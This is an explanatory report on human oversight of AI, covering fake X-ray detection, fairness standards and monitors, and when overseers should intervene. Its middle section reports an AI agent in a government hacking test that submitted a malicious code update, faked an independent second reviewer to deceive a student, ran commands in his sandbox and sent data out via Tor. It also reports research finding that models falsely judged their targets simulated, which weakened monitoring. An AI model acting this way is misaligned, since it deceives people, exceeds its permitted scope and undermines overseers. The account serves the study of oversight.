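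Radiologists learn to look for what is wrong with a patient, but the fake images often looked too perfect, according to Mickael Tordjman, one of the researchers. The bones were too smooth, the spines too straight and the lungs too symmetrical. The researchers recommend training people to look for these features. But the features come from particular image generators, and newer generators may not produce them. A radiologist who has learned the old signs may then trust a fake because it lacks them.

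The study also tested AI models on the ChatGPT images. GPT-4o, which had made them, was right on 85%, GPT-5 on 83%, Llama 4 Maverick on 59%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 56%. On the RoentGen images, the models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%. Newer models have replaced all four, so these scores are a poor guide to what software can do today. But they show that accuracy can vary as much among models as among people, and that a hospital would have to test a detector on the kind of fake it expects.

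All the fakes in this study were entirely fabricated images. A real scan with one small change might be harder to recognise as fake, because the rest of it would be genuine. But a hospital could compare the altered scan with the scanner's copy, while the radiologists in the study had no original to consult.

### A reviewer who nearly changed his mind

In July 2026, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, faced an attacker that could argue with him, unlike the images the radiologists examined. He was looking for open-source projects to work on after more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships. On the code-sharing site GitHub, he found a proposed update to a network scanning program called myNetwork. It looked like a routine repair, and the user who submitted it claimed to have reviewed it already. Demir concluded that it contained a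 hidden program for installing malware, and he posted a public warning to the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

The submitter replied that the update was harmless. Then a second user, apparently an engineer in Germany, said they had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." The physicians who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI had doubted themselves similarly. Demir ran the code in an isolated environment and asked the chatbot Claude to help him assess it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Both checks supported his suspicion. The maintainer agreed and rejected the update for security reasons.

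Both users were the same AI agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing how well AI models could solve a hacking exercise, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, had mistaken the project for part of the exercise. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the second user's comment a few minutes after its own reply, so that it would look like independent feedback. Afterwards it thanked the second user for the "independent verification".

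This could have worked because a competent reviewer's approval is evidence that an update is harmless. Suppose the maintainer thinks there is a 50% chance that the update is malicious, and a competent reviewer might approve 95% of harmless updates and 30% of malicious ones. That reviewer's approval would raise the chance that the update was harmless from 50% to 76%. But if the submitter controls the reviewer, the reviewer will approve the update whatever the code contains, so the maintainer should stay at 50% or become more suspicious. He therefore has to ask whether the second opinion is independent before he considers its content. Demir's checks were worth more than the argument on GitHub because the agent couldn't write their results.

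Accounts differ on what Demir saw first. *UK Cyber Test*, by the security company Socket, begins with malicious instructions in a related bug report. According to SC Media, he found that report while investigating the update. Running the code also carried some risk. Socket notes that it briefly let the agent run commands inside Demir's isolated environment, though the agent neither escaped nor obtained any passwords or keys. Demir's caution helped because the isolation also limited what the agent could reach.

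AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs, and found no evidence of real-world harm. It credits human judgment and ordinary good practice with preventing the worst outcomes. But it also concludes that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented them, and that a more capable agent would call for a technical barrier. That seems right, and Demir's case may even make human vigilance look more reliable than it is. He was there because he needed something for his CV. If the maintainer had accepted the update and nobody had noticed, the attempt might never have been reported, so a well-known catch like this one can't show how often reviewers catch such attempts.

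Demir was also not an overseer in Gaube and colleagues' sense, since nobody had assigned him to watch the agent or even told him that it existed. The people responsible for the agent, at the institute, learned of its behaviour from a different cue. On 28 July their security software flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had been going on since 25 July. The software was for general security monitoring and was not designed to follow the tests as they ran. AISI has since said that it is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, along with tighter controls on internet access.

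### Who should look for what

The software that raised the alarm at AISI detected unusual traffic, but people had to read the records to see that an agent was trying to deceive a stranger. Most organisations could divide the work in a similar way.

Security staff and their software are best at checks that don't depend on what the material means. They can check who opened a file, when it changed and whether an account has any history. They can also compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. If a hospital takes a fingerprint of each scan at the scanner and checks it again at the AI tool, it will catch a change made in between, however natural the altered image looks. Software can do this for all 20,000 scans. But a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the scan was originally genuine or belongs to the right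 patient. An intruder who uses a stolen password may also look like a colleague in the access log.

Spotting manipulation requires a domain expert when the evidence is in the content itself. A security analyst may find that a scan file changed at three in the morning but can't tell whether the bright patch missing from it was a bleed. The radiologist can, and she may also notice that a clear scan doesn't fit a patient who can't move one arm. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between developers, who might check technical functions against benchmarks, and domain experts, who judge outputs using their knowledge of the field and the context. The distinction is less clear for computer code, because Demir needed to understand programming to recognise the threat.

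The radiologist and the security team may each have half of the evidence. Odd logins and odd scans are each common enough to ignore, but an odd login an hour before an odd scan of the same patient is much more suspicious. A hospital will see the connection only if the radiologist knows whom to call and the security team treats her call as a reason to investigate, even when its own software shows nothing.

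AISI's follow-up research shows a difficulty with giving part of this work to software that reads an AI agent's stated reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the original test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A reviewer who reads that a target is simulated therefore has to check the claim against something other than the agent's explanation. In its October account of this work, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves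 as expected.

### What Article 15 requires of the system

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the work of resisting attacks to the system and its provider. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to do so consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives overseers a baseline for comparison. The system must also resist unauthorised third parties' attempts to exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance.

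To address weaknesses specific to AI, Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It lists manipulation of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model produce mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Article 15 is in the same section of the Act as Article 14, so it starts to apply on the same dates.

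The first two rows of the table above, training data and inputs, appear in this list almost word for word. Instructions hidden in a document probably count as inputs designed to make a model err, although the article doesn't mention them separately. False material shown to a reviewer fits less well. An attacker who invents a second reviewer exploits a person's trust and may leave the AI system untouched, so the overseer could be deceived even if the provider secures the system as Article 15 requires. Protecting her would fall mostly to the organisation she works for, which decides whose opinions reach her and whether she can access the original records.

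## Judging whether outputs are fair

Evidence such as a later scan or a digital fingerprint cannot settle whether an output was unfair. Two people may agree on every fact about a rejected application and still disagree about whether the rejection was fair, because they have different views of what the applicant was owed. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper on software that predicts reoffending, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

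An overseer first needs a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out. Without one, nobody can sort her objections into hits and false alarms. Suppose she reviews 100 decisions, of which ten are unfair by the standard she has learned. She objects to eight of those and to nine of the other 90, which gives her a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. Her employer then grades her by another standard, under which a different ten decisions are unfair, and she objected to only two of them. Her d′ is now about 0.1, although her objections are the same. More training in spotting unfairness won't help her if nobody told her which kind to look for. An employer who tests overseers with planted unfair outputs has already chosen a standard, perhaps without noticing.

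### Unfair to one person or to a group

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) distinguish individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people, from group fairness, which requires some kind of parity between groups. They define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases similarly, without justification.

An overseer can spot possible unfairness to one person by comparing just two files. If two applicants have the same marks and test results but the system scores one at 80 and the other at 55, the difference needs explaining. There may be a good reason for it, so the overseer has to look for one before calling the score unfair.

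Unfairness between groups shows up only in totals. A system that selects 50% of men and 48% of women also rejects many men, so no single rejection of a woman will look odd. An auditor would need about 9,800 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of finding that gap statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested how 14 large language models screen job applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black applicants, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. An overseer who watches only for bias in favour of White applicants could miss a bias in the opposite direction.

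### One table, several standards

Suppose a university uses an AI system to select students for a course, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group A are qualified, as are 30 in group B. The system selects 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 54 of 60 | 27 of 30 |
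| Unqualified applicants selected | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 58% | 34% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 93% | 79% |
| Share of those rejected who are qualified | 14% | 5% |

An overseer who compares error rates will find nothing wrong, because qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected whichever group they are in, and the same is true of unqualified applicants. A colleague who thinks the two groups should have equal selection rates will object that group B's rate is 34% while the other group's is 58%. They disagree, but neither has made a factual mistake.

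Group B can also object that an offer of a place is weaker evidence that a student is qualified when the student comes from group B, which could harm the group's students if their teachers know the figures. Group A can object that its rejected applicants are about three times as likely to have been qualified as group B's.

It would be convenient if a better system could satisfy everyone, but the arithmetic mostly rules this out. If $q$ is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, the share of its selected students who are qualified is

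$$\frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)}$$

This depends on $q$, so two groups with different values of $q$ will get different results from the same error rates. The only useful exception is a system that never selects an unqualified applicant.

The university can equalise another row of the table, but unqualified applicants' chances of admission would then differ between the groups. To raise the share of group B's admitted applicants who are qualified from 79% to 93%, while still selecting 27 qualified applicants, it could take only two of the 70 unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant's chance would then be 3% in group B and 10% in group A. To raise group B's selection rate to 58%, it would have to admit 24 more people, of whom at most three are qualified, so at least 40% of group B's unqualified applicants would get in.

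American courts have had a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Lippert-Rasmussen recounts in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that critics objected to COMPAS because it had a higher false positive rate for Black offenders than for White ones. Others replied that fairness requires only calibration across groups, which means roughly that a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) describes calibration as a first basic goal in research on the subject. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that calibration can be the only test of fairness, because in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of it makes a decision unfairly biased. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right about the numbers, for much the same reason as the two overseers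 of the university's system.

Hiding people's group from a system doesn't settle what counts as fair. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that risk tools that don't use gender tend to overestimate the risk that women will reoffend and underestimate it for men. Adding gender as an input can usually correct this, but someone who thinks fairness means ignoring gender will consider the correction unfair. The paper also warns that using race as an input could reinforce harmful beliefs about inherent differences between groups, so better calibration may not justify it.

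Deciding who counts as "qualified" also involves a judgment. If the university bases its definition on the marks that teachers gave earlier students, and those teachers marked group B too harshly, then more than 30 of group B's applicants deserve a place and the error rates in the table only appear equal. Biewer and colleagues draw on a distinction from legal scholarship between "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" measures. A bias preserving measure takes past results as the benchmark and requires only that the system add no new bias, for example by keeping error rates equal. A bias transforming measure doesn't treat past results as neutral, so someone has to decide which differences the system may produce.

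### When professionals know that the AI discriminates

Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together. One of the larger ones is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up numbers and then played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among their inputs, and the "fair" models did not.

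That summer, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. Some worked alone, and others saw grades from either a fair model or a generic one. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result shows that they gave the advice about the same weight whether or not they knew it was discriminatory.

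The advice still affected who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, their choices went against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. One chapter of the researchers' full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes the gender result differently. It reports that both kinds of AI reduced an existing bias against men, and that the generic AI produced a bias against women among male participants. On that reading, an overseer who cares only about the overall balance between the sexes could conclude that a discriminatory AI had made decisions fairer, while one who objects to judging people by sex at all would conclude that it had made them less fair.

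Pay may explain part of the result. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well, but nothing extra for being fair. The generic hiring model, which discriminated, was also more accurate than the fair one (91.3% compared with 84.5%), although the researchers didn't test the models on fresh data. The professionals therefore had no financial reason to give the discriminatory model less weight. Many employers probably create similar incentives.

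Participants also rated the two kinds of AI as equally fair. By contrast, in the hiring experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet*, people who noticed that an algorithm was biased were more likely to rate it as unfair. Perhaps a bias affects people's ratings more when they find it themselves than when they read about it in the instructions, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

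Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When their view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned how decisions had turned out. Thirteen volunteers can't represent two professions, but their answers are consistent with the experiment's results. An employer that wants its staff to override discriminatory advice will have to tell them to, and define what counts as discriminatory.

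### Biased advice and biased use of advice

Participants in a later American experiment followed a biased AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people four minutes to pick three of five male job candidates. Four were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so a careful participant had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

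For high-status jobs, participants working without AI favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Participants who rated the AI's advice as poor still shifted their choices towards it in some conditions.

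In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. This may understate how readily they accepted it. Even when the AI recommended one group exclusively, the most obvious form of bias, participants followed it in roughly 85–91% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task seemed to shift choices against the usual stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

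The study's design made the AI's advice easy to accept. The candidates were equally good, so following the advice did not lead to worse selections, and nobody could have shown that any one choice was wrong. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up 1,526 sets of choices. A recruiter who reviews each shortlist carefully could likewise follow biased advice for years without noticing.

Bias can also enter through the way people use a score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people, recruited online, to estimate the risk that defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants. Some also saw a prediction from a model that didn't use race and was well calibrated overall. Green and Chen measured its influence on the judgment of each defendant as

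$$I = \frac{t - c}{r - c}$$

where $r$ is the model's prediction, $t$ is the average estimate by people who saw it, and $c$ is the average estimate by people who didn't. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

When the model's risk score was lower than people's own estimates, it influenced them about equally for Black and White defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9% greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for White ones (0.54). For example, people who would have estimated the risk at 30% would, after seeing a score of 40%, move on average to 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a White one. Participants also gave estimates above the model's score in 30% of cases with Black defendants and 22% with White ones.

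Much of this seems to have come from participants counting the same facts twice. They raised their estimates for defendants with more prior convictions, though the model had already taken these into account. Black defendants had more prior convictions on average. When Green and Chen controlled for such features, race was not significantly associated with departures from the score, although it still affected how much a higher score raised participants' estimates.

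The percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. Where the model's prediction was the higher one, seeing it raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant by one test. The participants were also laypeople, not judges. But they were poor at assessing the model's fairness, as their ratings had no significant relationship with the gap in its false positive rates between the Black and White defendants they had seen. Each participant saw only 25 defendants, which gave them little evidence for their ratings.

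Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, argue that better predictions may not lead to better decisions if a score makes officials care more about risk and less about other values, such as a defendant's liberty. Using scores without bias wouldn't remove this problem. Chen has since described experiments on pretrial release and lending in which people who saw risk scores became more risk-averse and more biased, according to NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

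Evidence from real decisions is more reassuring. At the Allegheny County child welfare hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find that workers' willingness to follow the tool's recommendations differed by race in a way that would have added to past injustice. After the hotline adopted the tool, workers investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about White children. Whether the new rates were fairer again depends on the standard of fairness used.

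### Software that looks for unfair treatment

Biewer and colleagues propose a fairness monitor, software that checks each output for unfairness to an individual while the system is in use. In their imaginary example, an AI system scores applicants for a PhD programme using their grades, a test result and the ranking of their last university. An employee called Unica rejects everyone below a certain score unless she finds a problem with the scoring. With 4,096 applicants, she can't check every case closely.

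The monitor compares each real applicant with invented ones. It changes the applicant's details, has the system score the invented person, and checks whether the two scores differ by more than the two people do. To run it, someone must supply three things: a measure of how different two applicants are ($d_{\text{in}}$), a measure of how different two scores are ($d_{\text{out}}$), and a rule $f$ for how large a difference in scores a given difference between applicants can justify. For a real applicant $i$, an invented one $i'$ and a scoring system $P$, the fairness score is

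$$F(i,i') = f\big(d_{\text{in}}(i,i')\big) - d_{\text{out}}\big(P(i),P(i')\big)$$

A negative result means the scores are further apart than the rule allows. Suppose two applicants are so alike that the rule allows a gap of five points, but the system gives them 62 and 74. Their scores are 12 points apart, so the result is 5 − 12 = −7. To let Unica compare cases, the monitor divides this by the allowed gap, which gives −1.4.

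The monitor keeps varying the invented applicant to find the lowest result, sometimes accepting a change that raises the result so that it doesn't get stuck. It stops at a time limit and shows Unica the worst comparison it has found. If it compared real applicants only with each other, which would be simpler, it could miss unfair treatment of an applicant when nobody similar had applied in the same year.

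In the example, the monitor flags three people. Alexa has a low score, but an invented applicant who is identical except for having attended the university ranked just below hers scores much higher. Unica finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which isn't true of the other university. John has an average score, but a similar invented applicant scores far lower. Unica checks John's record, finds it weak and rejects him. Eugene's score also looks too high, but he would have passed the first stage anyway, so nothing changes for him.

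In Alexa's case, the system had no information about race, and the monitor found only a strange jump in the scores. Unica had to find out who attends the two universities and decide whether anything justified the difference. She also has to dismiss false alarms, because some invented applicants will be implausible. Biewer and colleagues accept these alarms in order to miss fewer unfair cases.

The monitor's search may run out of time before it finds a bad comparison, so a clean result doesn't prove fairness. The monitor also doesn't check for unfairness between groups. All 200 applicants in the two-group example could pass the monitor's check while the selection rates stayed at 58% and 34%. Nor can it detect that an applicant's grades were already unfair. Biewer and colleagues' admissions case is hypothetical, and they call for empirical studies of whether monitors help overseers.

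The hardest part is choosing the measures and the rule. Suppose two applicants have identical grades, but one took two years longer because she was caring for a parent. If the measure treats the extra years as a large difference, the monitor will accept a much lower score for her, but if it ignores them, the monitor will flag the same score as unfair. Someone has to make that choice before the monitor can run. Biewer and colleagues describe finding suitable settings as an open research problem. They think responsibility for it extends beyond developers to government authorities, supervisory bodies and certifiers, who can enforce adequate settings.

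### Who should choose the standard

There is a good case for leaving much of this to the overseer. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of a teacher who talks to a student doing badly in exams and assignments, and learns that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings. She can then offer him more time or a different kind of assessment, whereas a rigid standard would penalise him. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) makes a similar argument for bank staff, reasoning that real lives are often too complex for purely algorithmic models. Biewer and colleagues also doubt that anyone can write down in advance everything that might justify treating two similar people differently.

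But discretion can also be unfair. If Unica favours equal error rates and her colleague favours equal selection rates, an applicant's chances may depend on which of them reviews the file. Overseers can also be partial. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, German and Italian professionals said they preferred applicants of their own nationality. And an employee who puts the company first is badly placed to decide what it owes to the people it turns away. *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

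Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, draws on democratic theory to argue that institutions should plan for fallible overseers, just as democracies can earn trust by planning for the possibility that office-holders will fail. He proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. Applied to the choice of a fairness standard, they might require a public body to decide as a group, publish its reasons, reconsider the standard every few years, and let people challenge it in court. Laux intends the principles mainly for public institutions, though he thinks they can also be relevant to private companies.

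Corrêa and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act mentions fairness five times but doesn't define it in its binding part. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, links fairness to equal access, gender equality, cultural diversity and avoiding discriminatory effects. EU law also forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex and ethnic origin. But an overseer couldn't work out from these general aims which row of the two-group table has to be equal.

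The distinction between individuals and groups suggests a way to divide the decision. A group standard affects every applicant, and a single overseer has neither the group totals needed to apply it nor a mandate to choose it. Law or a public procedure should probably set the standard. If neither does, the organisation should at least record its choice in writing before the system is used. Exceptions for individuals are better left to the overseer, provided she records her reasons.

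Those exceptions need checking too. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations review overrides for signs of bias. For example, a teacher may grant extensions only to students whose problems she easily understands. Each extension may be justified, but over a year most could go to one group, and she is unlikely to notice unless someone shows her the totals.

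## Deciding to intervene and intervening

A person who finds or suspects a problem still has to decide what to do about it. This applies to a teacher who sees from the totals that her extensions have favoured one group, a radiologist who suspects a missed bleed, and a safety officer who counts too many errors in a week. They can choose from a wide range of interventions, and a bad choice can do more harm than the original problem.

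### From one report to the whole system

For the head CT tool, the range might look like this, from the smallest intervention to the largest:

| Intervention | Who can do it | How fast | Cost if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore or correct one output | The radiologist reading the scan | Seconds to minutes | One patient gets a wrong diagnosis |
| Ask for a second view | The radiologist, if a colleague is free | Minutes to hours | A colleague's time and a delay for the patient |
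| Escalate a case or a pattern | Anyone who knows whom to call | Minutes to days | Senior staff lose time and may take the next report less seriously |
| Switch off one function | The clinical lead, with the IT department | Minutes to hours | Staff lose something useful, such as the sorting of scans by urgency |
| Halt the system | The clinical lead, or anyone with a stop button | Seconds with a button, days through a committee | Every patient goes without the tool's help until it restarts |
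| Retrain the system | The developer | Weeks to months | The new version may make errors that the old one didn't |
| Withdraw the system | The hospital or the vendor | Days to months | Patients lose a tool that worked, perhaps in many hospitals |

A radiologist can take any of the first three steps during a shift. Often she should both correct the report, to protect the current patient, and escalate the pattern of errors, which may protect later patients. She can't retrain the tool herself. Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening in an AI system may require changes to the model, its data or the way people work with it, so someone has to know who maintains each part.

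They also distinguish interventions that an organisation fixes in advance from those that an overseer works out at the time. A hospital could, for example, require staff to switch the tool off whenever it gives 20 scans in a row the same score. Such a rule saves time and means that a junior doctor doesn't have to argue with her boss about switching the tool off, but it covers only failures that somebody foresaw.

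The EU's AI Act makes some of the larger interventions legal duties. Under *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. The organisation must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. *Article 20* requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply with the Act. These duties, like those in Article 14, don't apply before December 2027.

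### When to accept, escalate or override

Suppose that accepting a wrong output costs 100, overriding a correct one costs 20, and escalating costs 5 and always settles the matter. The units could be money or some measure of harm to patients. If the overseer thinks that an output has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the expected costs are

$$\text{accept: } 100p \qquad \text{override: } 20(1-p) \qquad \text{escalate: } 5$$

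Accepting has the lowest expected loss when $100p$ is below 5, so when the chance of error is below 5%. Overriding has the lowest expected loss when $20(1-p)$ is below 5, so when the chance of error is above 75%. Between 5% and 75%, she should escalate.

Now suppose that the only senior radiologist is in surgery and the patient may be bleeding. If the delay raises the expected loss of escalation to 25, escalating is never the best choice. Accepting and overriding have the same expected loss when $100p = 20(1-p)$, or $p = 1/6$, so the overseer should override when the chance of error is above about 17%.

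| Chance that the output is wrong | Accept | Override | Best choice if escalation costs 5 | Best choice if escalation costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 19.6 | Accept | Accept |
| 22% | 22 | 15.6 | Escalate | Override |
| 90% | 90 | 2 | Override | Override |

The middle row describes an average objection by the imaginary radiologist, who was right in 14 of her 63 objections. At these costs, the tool's 20 errors on her 1,000 scans would cost 2,000 with no overseer. If the hospital overrides the tool every time she objects, the total falls to 1,580. If she instead escalates all 63 cases at a cost of 5 each, it falls to 915, but at 25 each, the total rises to 2,175, which is worse than having no overseer.

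A radiologist should be readier to raise a doubt when the penalty for escalating is low. With her sensitivity and a 2% error rate, her best criterion for raising a doubt is about 0.44 when escalation carries a penalty of 5, but about 1.05 when she can only accept or override. A hospital that closes its escalation line at night should therefore expect a careful radiologist to let more doubtful outputs pass.

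Escalation can still lead to the wrong decision. If the senior radiologist is right only 90% of the time, escalating has an average cost of $7 + 8p$ and is the best choice over a narrower range, from about 8% to 46%.

### Whether the overseer can act

Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for successful intervention. The first is capability, which means that the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation, and can coordinate with others who share the job. The second is feasibility, which means that a suitable intervention is available and would reduce the risk without requiring too much effort or money or causing too much disruption.

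An overseer's authority to intervene is of little use if the controls don't work. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They add that the right controls depend on the system. A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button or manual controls. The overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

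The skill an overseer needs depends on the intervention. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that correcting a machine's output requires a person to be about as good at the task as the machine, whereas aborting the task requires only recognising that something is wrong. A receptionist could notice that a CT report belongs to another patient and stop it from going out, but she couldn't write the right one. However, Chiodo and colleagues think that people whose jobs offer only "proceed" or "halt" may be especially likely to lack the courage to halt a process, or to doubt that they are allowed to.

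An overseer's willingness to intervene depends partly on the consequences she would face for a mistake. Suppose her hospital blames her equally for accepting a wrong output and for overriding a correct one. To protect herself, she should override only when the chance of error exceeds 50%, although a threshold of 17% would be better for patients. If the hospital excuses anyone who followed the AI tool, she has no selfish reason to override it.

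Research on bail suggests that concern about blame affects whether judges follow an algorithm's recommendations. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision, since a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice presumably expects less blame if that person commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

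An overseer who has the authority, skill and will to act may still find it isn't feasible to intervene. If every override requires a five-minute form, the radiologist's 63 objections per 1,000 scans require more than five hours of paperwork. At a hospital that does 20,000 head scans a year, that adds up to 105 hours a year. She may well start objecting only in the worst cases, and a manager who looks only at the falling override rate could think the tool had improved.

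### Acting before the harm arrives

An intervention also has to come in time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The slowest step in an intervention varies from case to case. The AI Security Institute took three days to notice its agent's attacks but no more than an hour to stop them, so a faster way to stop them would have made almost no difference. When a car hands back control on a motorway, an alarm alerts the driver, who then has only a few seconds to complete the remaining steps.

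In conditionally automated driving, a person may watch a film while the car drives but must take over when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between this signal and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 average takeover times, mostly from separate experimental conditions, found an overall average of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers gave shorter times, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

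At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds. By then the driver has only begun to steer or brake and still has to complete the manoeuvre, so takeover time is the minimum a driver needs. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, so a system designed around the average would leave many people too little time.

The studies in the review recommend a time budget of 5 to 15 seconds for drivers to take over. Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended budgets leave an average of 6 seconds after the driver first responds, more than twice the average takeover time in the same studies. More time isn't always better, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Drivers also tend to respond more slowly when they have longer. In one experiment, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget.

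A fixed time budget suits some conditions better than others. One study found 7 seconds suitable at 100–130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will take in each situation and add a buffer. The idea is promising, but the car needs a reliable prediction before it sends the request. Liang and colleagues say that research on several of the signals that might provide one, such as heart rate, is still at an early stage.

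When people don't have time for the three steps, neither training nor a better alarm will solve the problem, so designers have to slow the process down or let an automatic safeguard, such as Baum and Laux's emergency brake, act first.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping an AI system can itself be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors over a busy street could fall on someone, and a car that brakes to a standstill in the fast lane could be hit from behind. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, a stop button should bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

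Switching off automation doesn't remove the danger that led someone to switch it off. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings from ordinary drivers whose cars controlled speed and steering under their supervision. They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged, and compared the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in the five seconds before and after. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the lowest time to collision came after the driver had taken over. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance disengaged.

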